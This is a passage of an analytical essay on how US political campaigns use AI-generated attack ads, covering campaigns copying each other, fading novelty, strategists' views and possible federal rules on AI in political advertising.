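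If simulated voters behave like real ones, a campaign could use them to predict which groups will resent an attack before releasing it. That resemblance is very uncertain, and a consultant who already overrates attacks may find a simulation that supports that view. AI microtargeting seems to have limited effects, so tailoring may change the tone each voter sees without changing many votes.

Researchers could test this with the platforms' public ad archives by comparing the versions of an ad that one sponsor shows to different groups. If the tone is the same across groups, campaigns are not tailoring ads in this way. Calls and private messages leave no such record, so a campaign that wanted to hide its attacks would have good reason to use them.

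### How campaigns learn from one another

Campaigns seem to copy AI attacks because they see others using them, without waiting for proof that the attacks win votes. In the Texas Republican primary, Ken Paxton's campaign began running AI ads in January 2026, and John Cornyn's campaign answered in kind. Neither campaign could have known by then whether such ads worked, but leaving a rival's ridicule unanswered probably felt riskier than responding with similar ads.

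Campaigns can see a video's views and press coverage but not its effect on votes, so copying what appears to work is a poor way to learn what wins votes. FiftyPlusOne speculated that AI videos mostly attract influencers and donations, based on Spencer Pratt's campaign for mayor of Los Angeles, where fans in other cities couldn't vote. A campaign elsewhere that copied the videos because they were popular might mistake a fundraising method for a way to win votes.

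#### When the novelty wears off

This kind of attention depends on novelty, which is already fading in places. The Washington Examiner reports that the Alabama ad with the AI raccoon failed to catch on and that many people called it "creepy". Unpaid mockery should lose attention first because people have to choose to share it, whereas a campaign can keep a dull ad on television for as long as it can afford the airtime.

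Campaigns that notice the decline could make more lifelike videos, or stranger ones, which risk more backlash. The ad against Brown impressed Franz because it put the candidate into a simple scene that made the message clear, and he thinks much of persuasion comes from the "emotional punch". If other professionals share his taste, AI attacks will become less cartoonish as they become more common, which would make them harder to tell from real footage even if nobody set out to deceive. This forecast would be wrong if AI ads in 2028 still spread mainly because they are absurd.

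#### What strategists say they learned

The Republican strategists who spoke to Javaid did not conclude from their losses that they should stop using AI ads. National Journal's *The AI arms race that could define 2028* (2026) reports strategists' warnings that candidates who don't adopt AI could be doomed. Strategists who spoke to Reuters before the election called AI videos persuasive and cheap, though they said campaigns should use them ethically. The strategists' enthusiasm is good evidence that they will recommend AI ads next time, though it is not strong evidence that the ads work.

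But their advice concerns AI in general, and a campaign could follow it by using AI only for translation, fundraising emails and voter research. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, thinks Paxton should have used Talarico's real quotes alone, since by adding AI he risked "conflating himself with all this AI backlash". A campaign that took her advice would still attack, but with ordinary footage. Winners could also advise candidates to promote themselves by boasting, as Talarico did, that humans made their ads. The boast will be less effective if every candidate makes it, and voters will have trouble checking it.

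#### A change in the law

A new federal law could make all of these forecasts wrong for the United States. The Washington Examiner, citing Axios, reported in June that Democrats planned to pursue a ban or restrictions on AI in political ads if they won big in November. They won, but a bill would need either President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and Trump himself posts AI videos of his opponents.

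The mix would depend on the details of the rules. A ban on fake depictions of opponents would discourage only attacks. Requiring a notice on every AI ad would also discourage honest self-promotion. In a 2026 experiment by Matthew Dempsey, cited by Gueorguieva and colleagues, voters found candidates less authentic and less trustworthy after learning that AI had helped make their materials. A campaign that had to label both a dubbed speech and a fake depiction of an opponent might drop the speech first, because people can dislike an attack and still think less of its target.
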